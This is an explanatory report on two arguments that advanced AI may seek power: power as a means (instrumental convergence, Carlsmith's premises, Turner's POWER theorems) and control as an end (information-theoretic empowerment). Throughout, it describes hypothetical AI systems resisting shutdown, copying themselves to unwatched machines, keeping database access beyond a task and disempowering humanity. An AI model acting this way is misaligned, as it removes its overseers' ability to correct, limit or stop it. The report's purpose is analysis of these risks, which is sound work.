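# Control as an end and power as a means: two arguments that advanced AI is dangerous

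## Means, ends and the argument that AI will seek power

In research on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to affect the world. Examples include acquiring money or computers, copying itself to machines its operators do not watch, winning influence over people and resisting attempts to switch it off. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that sufficiently capable AI systems will tend to seek power even if nobody asks them to, and that this could end in disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control over its future.

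An AI system might seek power for two different reasons. The better-known argument treats power as a means. Power usually helps an agent achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, so a clever enough agent will try to get some. The less familiar argument is that training could leave an agent wanting control as an end, so that it seeks more and more ability to sense and act for no further purpose. The two arguments predict much of the same behaviour, but they rest on different assumptions, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the other.

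### Agents, final goals and instrumental goals

Both arguments concern agents, in a broad sense of the word. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) called a system intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gave a more exact definition, on which a system plans as an agent if it uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. The system only has to come close enough to planning that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. It need not be conscious or contain a formula for its goal.

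Carlsmith adds the condition of strategic awareness. A strategically aware agent has a broad enough model of the world to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because it models only the game of Go.

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to achieve something else, while a final goal (also called a "terminal goal") is something the agent wants for its own sake. A tenant who wants money to pay the rent has an instrumental goal, and would lose that reason to earn if the landlord waived the rent. A miser has money as a final goal, so free housing would change nothing. The tenant and the miser may behave identically in the week before the rent is due. They behave differently when the money stops being useful, or when keeping it gets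 in the way of what the tenant wanted it for.

The same holds for survival. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot does not need to fear death to step out of the way of a truck. It only has to recognize that it can't deliver the coffee if it is crushed. But if destroying itself somehow became the best way to get the coffee delivered, a robot with no survival instinct might do so more readily than a human would. An agent that valued its own survival as an end would have a reason not to.

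### Instrumental convergence

The argument from power as a means starts from the observation that very different final goals call for some of the same instrumental goals. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal, winning at chess, seems harmless. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so Omohundro expected a sufficiently powerful one to resist being switched off. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, because more computers would help it play better. Space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting people to get them.

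Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, and claimed that they would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so the claim is about what happens by default and leaves room for careful design to prevent it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a thesis he called instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, several instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Under his orthogonality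 thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses explain why a superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi could threaten people without being hostile to them. It could use the matter in their bodies, and they might interfere with its goal.

Even an agent with a modest goal may seek more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking the count, and it would never have a reason to stop if nothing else it could do had higher expected value.

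Bostrom also put limits on each of the five goals, though later retellings tend to omit them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Software that can copy itself freely does not need to protect any particular body. An agent that lacks the technology to turn raw matter into something useful, or that faces equally strong rivals, may lose more than it gains by expanding.

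Instrumental convergence conflates the claim that power is useful with the claim that AI systems will seek it, and the first claim is more secure. It is close to a truism that power is useful for most goals, because Carlsmith and others use "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Turner and colleagues have also proved theorems to this effect for simplified environments. The claim that AI systems will actually seek power is an empirical prediction. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as a default tendency among agents with most possible final goals, at least if they are instrumentally rational. Even if there is such a tendency, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) observe in *Artificial Intelligence* that what matters in the end is whether power serves the goals future AI systems will actually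 have, which may not be typical of all possible goals.

### Where the thesis enters the argument for catastrophe

By itself, instrumental convergence says nothing about how likely a disaster is. Carlsmith built it into a longer argument with six premises, all of them about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as science, engineering or military strategy, and that also plan as agents and have strategic awareness.
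2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems of this kind that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. **(This premise depends on instrumental convergence.)**
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and together cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
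5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and in 2021 put the probability of all of them together at about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent in a note added to the report.

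Premise 3 relies on instrumental convergence because AI systems can fail in many ways that don't involve power. Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but whose flawed objectives lead it to supply only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but the system is not trying to gain power and will not resist the engineers who come to repair it. According to instrumental convergence, however, a strategically aware system that makes plans in pursuit of a faulty objective will generally have reason to seek power to achieve it, and will be able to recognize this. On this view, almost any flaw in a system's goals could lead to power-seeking, so avoiding power-seeking becomes nearly as hard as getting the goals right. This reasoning in turn supports Premise 4.

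Carlsmith does not claim that the connection is logically necessary. A grid system might plan cleverly to favour one town and never consider plans that involve seizing anything. But it would have to repeatedly overlook a means that is useful according to its own model of the world, and Carlsmith doubts that developers could easily train a system to do this.

Premise 3 covers any system that seeks power in unintended ways because of problems with its objectives, whether it wants power as a means or as an end. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would therefore satisfy the premise without instrumental convergence, since the unwanted final goal would itself be the problem with its objectives. The other five premises could stay as they are. Carlsmith acknowledged this possibility in two footnotes, where he remarked that an agent might come to value power intrinsically if power had accompanied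 good performance in training, but he set it aside to concentrate on power's usefulness.

### Three ways for AI to end up with power

Carlsmith cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo for that possibility. In 2020, Ngo had distinguished three ways in which AI systems might come to have too much power over humans. They might pursue power for the sake of other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for instance because people handed it to them. A program that trades very successfully on the stock market without understanding how its profits affect society would be an example of the third.

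Ngo noted that most of the debate had been about power as a means and that nobody had explored power as an end in much depth, though he thought it important. One reason lies in how much the argument from means asks of an agent. Ngo broke agency down into six traits, each a matter of degree:

- an understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning over many possible courses of action
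- choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- sensitivity to effects far away in space and time
- internal unity behind a single plan
- flexibility when circumstances change

An agent that seeks power as a means on a dangerous scale needs a considerable degree of these traits, a final goal large enough to make power worth having, and a readiness to follow its reasoning to extreme conclusions. An agent that wants power for its own sake can do without much of this. It doesn't have to work out that power is useful, and it may seek influence while lacking many of these traits.

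Ngo observed that humans took over the planet without anyone making plans that spanned centuries. Many individuals extended their influence a little, by making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield. Evolution had also given them short-term drives, including a drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of human ambition comes from reasoning about what power is good for.

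This reduces how capable a system must be to want power, but not how capable it must be to get it. A system that cannot plan more than a few steps ahead may try to acquire every permission it can and still be easy to stop. Ngo's observation matters most for systems that are already very capable in some respects and deficient in others, or for large numbers of systems whose small gains add up.

Bales and colleagues mention that people might also deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. Power could then be a final goal for those systems, and the worry would not rely on instrumental convergence either.

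### A control drive and a control-maximiser

"Wanting control as an end" can describe two rather different agents. One has a control drive, a learned tendency to value sensing and acting capacity for itself, alone or alongside other goals. The other is a control-maximiser, the pure case, whose only final goal is to have more of that capacity. (Researchers have proposed a way to measure it in bits, under the name of empowerment.)

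Suppose a company uses an AI system to analyse sales figures. If the system has a control drive as one motive among several, it may ask for access to databases that the analysis does not require, and keep that access afterwards. It may also do the analysis well, because it values that too, and give up the access when a manager objects. A control-maximiser in the same job would do the analysis well only to gain more access, and would give way to the manager only to keep the access it had or gain more later.

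Omohundro's term "drives" can be confusing here, because he uses it for instrumental goals. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, though doing so serves many ends for most people in modern societies. A control drive is closer to such an urge, because the agent values control whether or not it is useful for anything else.

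Many objections to the idea of AI that wants control apply only to a maximiser, an agent that wants nothing else. Two examples are that developers would notice such an agent, and that training on thousands of different tasks would surely instil some concern for the tasks. Both objections have some force against a maximiser, but little against a system that cares about its tasks and has also come to want access and influence. This weaker hypothesis is more plausible but also less alarming, because the agent's other motives may hold its desire for control in check.

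An objection to one argument may not apply to the other. If future AI systems have small, short-lived goals, for example, they would have much less reason to seek power as a means, but a drive for control would not depend on the size of their other goals. Evidence that training rarely turns useful means into final goals would instead weaken the argument that AI will seek control as an end.

Some writers on both sides of the wider debate might well say that control as an end adds almost no danger beyond that of power as a means. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow that a superintelligence might want to become larger or smarter as a final goal. They expect it to expand whether or not it does, since expansion would serve whatever else it wanted. A reader who commented on *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*,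 a LessWrong post about AI that seeks power for its own sake, also saw no difference between the supposed intrinsic drives and the familiar instrumental ones. They are probably right if every dangerous AI system is a far-sighted planner with vast ambitions. A drive for control could matter more in less far-sighted or less ambitious systems, where the instrumental reasons for seeking power are weak or the system is poor at recognising them.

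## What a control-maximiser would maximise

To work out what a control-maximiser would do, we need a way to measure control, meaning the capacity to sense and act. Without one, we can't tell whether a robot with two cameras and one arm has more control than a robot with one camera and two arms, or how much control, if any, a password to a server full of files adds.

The usual measure of control comes from research on simulated animals and robots. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could guide any creature or machine without a designer choosing a goal for each. They noticed that a bacterium has more options when there is more sugar around it, as does a chimpanzee with a higher social rank or a person with more money in the bank. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting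 actions is too crude, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results, so Klyubin and colleagues measured information instead.

### The definition of empowerment

Let *A* be a sequence of actions and *S* the reading on the agent's sensors after the last of them. The agent's empowerment in its present situation is

empowerment = the maximum, over all probability distributions p(*A*), of I(*A*; *S*)

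An effect counts towards an agent's empowerment only if the agent can perceive it through its **sensor reading, *S***. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, this control adds nothing to your empowerment.

**The mutual information, I(*A*; *S*),** is the number of bits that the sensor reading carries about the actions, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. It equals H(*S*) − H(*S*|*A*). The first term is the uncertainty about the reading before we know what the agent did, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The quantity therefore combines the variety of outcomes with the agent's control over them, as Kiefer (2025) points out in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. A television showing static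 has plenty of variety, but the viewer's actions don't affect the pattern, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. A lamp that always matches its switch provides one bit. If it does the opposite one time in ten, it provides only 0.53.

The formula takes the maximum over p(*A*), a rule for choosing actions at random, with some more likely than others. It uses whichever rule would get the most information through to the sensors. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do, and two agents with the same body in the same place have the same empowerment even if one of them never moves. It also treats the actions as free choices, so a correlation does not count as control. For example, someone who carries an umbrella whenever the sky is dark does not control the rain, even though the two are correlated.

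Engineers call this maximum channel capacity and use it to measure how much information a noisy channel can carry. In empowerment, the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to its own sensors.

### A worked example

When every action has one certain outcome, the second term is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also titled *Empowerment*, show that the formula then reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

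Suppose an agent is on a large grid. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reports which cell it is in.

| Starting point | Steps | Cells it can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In the corner, two of the five actions run into a wall and leave the agent where it was. If the agent picked among the five with equal probability, it would stay put three times in five, and its sensor reading would carry only 1.37 bits of information about its actions. The formula gives 1.58 bits because the agent could choose its actions so that the three outcomes are equally likely. On the open grid, there are 25 sequences of two actions but only 13 destinations, since going north then east leads to the same cell as going east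 then north.

If the sensor instead reports only whether the agent is in the left or right half of the grid, the agent can move as freely as before, but its empowerment can never exceed 1 bit. It is 1 bit when the agent is close enough to the middle to choose which half it ends up in, and zero everywhere else.

Better sensing can also raise an agent's empowerment when its effect on the world stays the same. Salge and colleagues describe a simulated grid that contains a box. An agent that could push the box but not see it had the same empowerment everywhere. When its sensor also reported the box's position, its empowerment was higher near the box, because it could tell apart outcomes it was already producing. When the box was too heavy to push, seeing it made no difference to the agent's empowerment.

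A control-maximiser would therefore have little use for a camera pointed at something it cannot affect, unless the camera helps it predict what its own actions will do. Klyubin and colleagues tested this on a robot dog that tilted its head at random while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes put a book there. Depending on how finely they divided up the tilts and readings, the robot's empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without information about the book, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits with that information. The robot could not move the book, but information about whether it was there made the effect of each tilt more predictable.

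### Why a fixed body sets a ceiling

Empowerment cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible sensor readings, or the logarithm of the number of action sequences the body can perform. Klyubin and colleagues encountered the sensor limit in 2005, when they used simulated evolution to design bodies with high empowerment. Their agent moved on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor indicated which of several sampling points around the agent received the strongest signal.

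In one experiment they fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings and let the actions evolve. Near the source, four actions were enough to reach 4 bits, the most that 16 readings can carry. Twenty cells away, an agent whose jumps covered at most four cells in each direction reached only 2.81 bits, but with longer jumps it reached 4 bits there as well. In the reverse experiment they fixed the five ordinary moves and let the sensor evolve, with up to 20 sampling points. Near the source the best sensors reached 4.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 20. Four moves on an open grid can lead to 41 different cells, or 5.36 bits, so the sensor limited the agent.

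In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv moved the starting point away from the source one cell at a time. Up to 11 cells away, evolution produced a cluster of sampling points that roughly measured the agent's position relative to the source, and from 12 cells onwards an arc that measured only the source's direction. Nobody had programmed either design or the switch between them. Selecting for empowerment can therefore produce new kinds of sensor, at least in a very simple world where the experimenters decide which changes to the body are possible.

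An agent can thus raise its empowerment by moving to a part of the world where its present body has more influence, or by changing its body. Moving helps only up to a point. Salge and colleagues consider an agent that can look 100 steps ahead in a maze of 100 cells. It can reach every cell from every other cell, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits wherever it stands, and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the idea that all-powerful beings find no structure in the world to guide them.

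An unlimited desire for control therefore requires an agent that can add sensors and actuators, and whose goal includes control through the new ones. An agent that cared only about the pictures on its original camera would have nothing more to gain once it could produce every picture the camera can show. A control-maximiser in the worrying sense values whatever capacity to sense and act it will have later, including through equipment it does not have yet.

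The arithmetic also suggests that a control-maximiser would gain more from a large number of separate devices that it can both operate and monitor than from extending the reach of one device. On an open grid, an agent can reach 221 cells in 10 steps and 20,201 cells in 100 steps. Its empowerment rises from 7.79 to 14.30 bits, so ten times the range yields less than twice the control. If the agent instead has ten bodies, each on its own grid and with its own position sensor, each body can reach 5 cells in a single step. That gives 5<sup>10</sup> combinations of positions, or 23.2 bits. Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart, but in proportion to the number of independent pairs of sensor and actuator.

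If a goal is stated in bits, a switch for a city's electricity and a switch for a desk lamp are each worth one bit to an agent that can turn them on and off and see the result. The easiest bits to gain might be internal to the agent. Salge and colleagues note that an agent able to sense all its own past actions could tell every sequence of actions apart, so its empowerment would depend only on how many actions it could perform. A literal maximiser might therefore prefer a warehouse full of computer memory, which it could write to and read back, to a seat in government. It would still want the building, the electricity and some assurance that nobody would cut the power.

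The number of bits also depends on how precisely the sensors measure. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to its simulated sensors partly because a perfectly precise reading of a continuous quantity, such as position, would have infinite capacity. So "more control" has an exact meaning only after someone specifies the sensors' resolution and how far ahead the agent looks.

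### An empowerment term inside an ideal agent

A control-maximiser would want empowerment, but this doesn't show that any agent would come to want it. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that the most capable agents would, and that they can therefore seek power as an end as well as a means.

Their argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, weighs each by its probability given what it has observed, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. A later variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour and evaluates each action assuming it will behave as predicted, which avoids searching through every possible plan.

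The derivation has four steps:

1. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI's objective. The penalty is proportional to the divergence between the best possible policy and the agent's prediction of its own policy, and is zero when the two are the same.
2. Empowerment is hard to compute, so they use an approximation known as variational empowerment. It replaces the true probability that certain actions led to an outcome with a learned estimate, and never exceeds the true value.
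3. If the agent's prediction of its own policy serves as the learned estimate, variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus the divergence in step 1, added up over the steps of the plan.
4. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero, so variational empowerment rises to its maximum.

Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal reward-seeking agent also maximises empowerment. But step 4 shows only that the approximation becomes exact. The divergence is subtracted from the true empowerment, so reducing the divergence does not increase the true empowerment. Suppose an agent on the grid gets the most reward by sitting in a corner, and learns to do this perfectly. The divergence is then zero, but the agent has 1.58 bits of empowerment instead of the 2.32 it would have in the open, and the derivation does not imply that it would leave the corner.

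The result also depends on strong assumptions, most of which Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge. The true environment must be among those the agent considers possible, the agent must have unlimited computing power and memory, and it must be able to approximate empowerment in practice. Hayashi and Takahashi added the penalty in step 1 to generalise Self-AIXI, and setting its weight to zero gives back the original. The paper reports no experiments.

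They also give a more intuitive argument, in which an agent must choose between a region with many possible actions and one with few, and both offer the same short-term reward. They say an agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the first region because it offers more chance of discovering valuable strategies. That reason is instrumental, so an agent that cared only about reward would share it if it looked far enough ahead.

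Hayashi and Takahashi argue that an agent with a bonus for control can still end up performing as well as AIXI, for example if the weight on the bonus shrinks over time. Their argument supports a more modest conclusion, that excellent long-run performance would not prove that an agent had never valued control for its own sake. Whether ordinary training would give an agent such a bonus is a separate question, discussed later in the report.

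### Growiec's "local control"

In *Enter Local Control*, the economist Growiec (2022) describes control by the goals it combines rather than measuring it in bits. Growiec takes four of the goals identified by writers on instrumental convergence (self-preservation, resource acquisition, efficiency and creativity) and calls the pursuit of all four "local control maximization". Growiec applies this idea to living things in general and humans in particular. *On visions of a “good future” for humanity*, also by Growiec, explains that this control is local because each of us has limited information and influence. When people's spheres of influence overlap, they come into conflict over resources, though markets, contracts and courts now settle most of these conflicts without violence.

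Growiec expects advanced AI to pursue local control by default. In an online comment, Growiec added that such an AI may have a further final goal, such as making paperclips, but "need not have one", just as humanity probably has no goal beyond survival, multiplication and the things that support them.

Local control is easier to recognise than empowerment. We can see whether a company or an AI system is accumulating resources, but we can rarely calculate the capacity of the channel from its actions to its sensors. The two ideas overlap. An agent that no longer exists has no empowerment, so an empowerment maximiser would try to survive, and new resources and inventions would give it more to sense and act with. But "local control" has no unit and no rule for trading one ingredient against another, so we cannot use it to predict what an agent would do if it had to risk its survival to gain resources.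 Efficiency is another difficulty, because being efficient means getting more of something from the same inputs. If the agent has no other goal, that something can only be survival and more resources.

### Can an agent want control with no further end?

The difficulty with efficiency is part of a more general objection. Power is always power to do something. If there is nothing an agent wants to do, it is hard to see what it could want power for, so the idea of a control-maximiser may be confused.

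In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future good, or what seems to them a good. He thought that people have a restless desire for ever more power that ends only with death. He explained this desire by saying that nobody can be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more. Endlessly accumulating power is therefore not evidence of wanting it as an end.

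Nietzsche's "will to power" looks like a better model for control as an end. In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), the philosopher Bernard Reginster interprets it as a desire to overcome resistance in the pursuit of some other aim. A mountaineer may want the climb to be hard, but must also want to reach the top, or nothing about the mountain would count as resistance. On this interpretation, an agent could not have the will to power as its only desire. This would count against the idea of a control-maximiser, but not against that of an agent with a control drive, which may have other aims.

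Psychology does not settle the matter. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), studies indicate that people find low empowerment frustrating and perform better when highly empowered. But the people in those studies had a task to carry out, and a lack of control also made that task harder.

The best reply to the objection is that empowerment counts all the outcomes an agent could bring about and favours none of them. An agent on the open grid has the power to do something, because it can reach any of five cells. It can prefer a position from which it could reach thirteen without preferring any one of the thirteen. The formula gives every situation a number, and an agent that always chose the higher number would have consistent preferences. If Hobbes's definition is right, "power" is the wrong word for what this agent wants, but changing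 the word wouldn't change how the agent behaves. Reginster's argument is about overcoming obstacles, but a control-maximiser wants to have options. It doesn't need resistance, and would be better off without any that reduced its options.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make the same point mathematically. They note that the definition of empowerment doesn't refer to goals. In their example, a person has one of four goals and there are three time steps. A robot can empower the person in one of two ways. It can give them a board of seven switches that has nothing to do with any of the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Or the robot can let the person achieve whichever of the four goals they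 have. This comes to only 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the useless board.

Here the robot is maximising somebody else's empowerment, but a control-maximiser would make the same choice for itself. The example supports the claim that wanting control with no further end is coherent, since the preference for the board is definite. It also shows how far this desire can differ from wanting power as a means. Someone with one of four goals needs at most 2 bits of influence to pursue it, however many are available, whereas a control-maximiser would value every bit equally. Unlike empowerment, Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, does refer to goals, because it averages over many possible reward functions.

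Empowerment and the ability to achieve goals usually go together in less contrived cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was somebody's possible goal. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how reliably a person could achieve each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. The environments contained no useless switches, which favoured agreement, so the correlation could be much lower in a world full of irrelevant things to control.

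A control-maximiser favours no outcome, so it never has a reason to settle for one. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 using a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. The agent could push the cart left or right, and at each step it chose the push that would lead to higher empowerment over the next ten steps. It balanced the pole upright, although nobody had given it that task. An upright pole can still fall to either side, but once it has fallen too far, no push can bring it back.

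Klyubin and colleagues see this as an advantage for an agent whose goals may change. If it needed the pole to fall to the right, an upright pole would be an excellent starting point. An ordinary agent with that goal would then let the pole fall, but a control-maximiser would keep it balanced for as long as it could, because it values a pole that could still fall either way more than a fallen one.

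A control-maximiser would still give up some options now to have more later. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator that uses time and energy on a hunt, which limits what it can do for the moment, but lives longer if it catches its prey. Whether the hunt looks worthwhile depends on how far ahead the predator looks. Similarly, a control-maximiser with money might spend all of it on computers or on favours from influential people if it expected to gain control overall. It would not spend any on bringing about an outcome for its own sake, because it wants only control.

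## Objections to power as a means, tested against a control drive

A control-maximiser values options for their own sake. The agents in the better-known argument value options only as a means to other goals, and sceptics doubt that options help as often, or matter as much, as the argument requires. Many of these doubts concern a pair of theorems that give the most precise statement of the claim that power is useful for most goals.

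### POWER and the two theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modelled the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. The agent cares less about later rewards, at a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The POWER of a state *s* is

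POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V<sub>R</sub>(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V<sub>R</sub>(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted optimally under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer influence it. E is the average over many possible reward functions. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

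Their main example is a small world with two rooms and an off switch. The agent starts outside the rooms and makes one irreversible choice between entering the left room, entering the right room and shutting itself down. Each room has two spots. In the right room the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. In the left room it can stay at only one, and whenever it visits the other it must go straight back.

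Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only receive shutdown's reward. Either spot in the right room has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. In the left room, the spot where the agent can stay has a POWER of about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent cannot stay at the other spot even when its reward is higher.

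The theorems generalise from this example:

- **More options, more POWER.** If the things an agent can do from one state include a copy of everything it can do from another, with only the names of the states changed, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** If one action leaves the agent with a copy of everything another action would leave it, and more besides, the action that leaves more options is the best choice for most reward functions. (This assumes that the agent has no other route to the places in question.)

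"Most" has a technical meaning here. If you list all the versions of any reward function that you can make by swapping which states get which rewards, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The margin can be modest. In the two-room world with random rewards, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time goes right about 47 per cent of the time, goes left 29 per cent and shuts itself down 24 per cent.

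Shutdown does this well only because the agent has so few other states it could stay in. Turner and colleagues also prove that agents of this kind tend not to end up in any particular state when there are others they could stay in. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, whereas staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

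Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their agents act optimally in finite, fully observable worlds, whereas trained systems rarely act optimally and observe only part of their surroundings.

### How POWER differs from empowerment

Only POWER is defined in terms of goals, so it can differ from empowerment even in the two-room world. In the table, the agent's sensor reports its position, and the agent looks ten steps ahead. The POWER figures are for a very patient agent.

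| Where the agent is | POWER | Empowerment, counting final positions | Empowerment, counting whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Left room, where it can stay | 0.58 | 1 bit | 7.17 bits |
| Right room | 0.67 | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The usual definition of empowerment counts only the places where the agent could end up, so it rates the two rooms as equal. Turner and colleagues criticise it for this and mention that counting whole paths might fix it. That count would be higher for the right room, where ten free choices between two spots give 1,024 paths, than for the left room, which allows only 144.

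POWER also depends on which goals we consider possible. If the only possible goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER, but its empowerment would still be zero.

More importantly, each agent in the theorems wants its own reward, not POWER, which is an observer's summary of how well agents with various goals would do from a given position. Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fork in the road. One branch leads directly to a choice between two destinations. The other takes a longer route to the same two but also offers a third. The longer branch has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), yet it is the best choice only when the third destination is the best, which is one time in three. An agent that also valued options for their own sake would always have some reason to take the longer branch.

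### From useful to pursued, and from pursued to catastrophe

Even if AI systems seek power because it is useful, they may not seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate. "Goal Realization" is the claim that power would help achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that they are likely to seek so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first.

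Thorstad could use more money but also cares about other people, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point without appealing to scruples. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take a great deal of time and probably fail. Gallow argues that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence could get rich with few drawbacks is already assuming something about its desires.

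The best reply to Thorstad is that an AI system might lack the values that keep people from robbing banks. Developers often reward a proxy for what they want, and a system can learn a goal that fits its training but not the world outside. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they would have to be very large to lead to a takeover. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't take over the world to promote it. To do that, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that this harm hardly counted. Thorstad doubts that training would produce either error, partly because language models understand moral instructions well, as a later section discusses.

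This reply makes the argument from power as a means depend on what else the agent values. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who predicts catastrophe while claiming to know nothing about an AI system's goals, but it is less effective against someone who has independent reasons to expect a very ambitious agent with few scruples.

An agent may not want power even if power would be useful to it. This objection to the argument from power as a means doesn't apply to an agent with a control drive, because that agent already wants control. But an agent can want something for its own sake without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. A miser may decide not to rob a bank because prison would separate him from his money, or because he cares about the cashier.

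So the strength of the desire still matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise this issue about power in general, and compare AI systems to nation-states. A state may seek power without trying to obliterate its competitors, since it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them. An agent with a control drive and other values will take a step towards more control only if

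weight on control × control gained > expected loss to everything else it values

An AI that has control as a final goal gives it some weight, but not necessarily enough to outweigh an instruction to stop, let alone the welfare of humanity. For a control-maximiser, the only reason not to try to gain control is the control it might lose if the attempt failed, so it may be very cautious but has no scruples.

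Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' results concern the wrong stage of the argument. If agents tend to avoid being shut down, this helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would be trying to. An agent that seeks power in Turner and colleagues' sense may only want to be in a better position to save the whales, for example. They do conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

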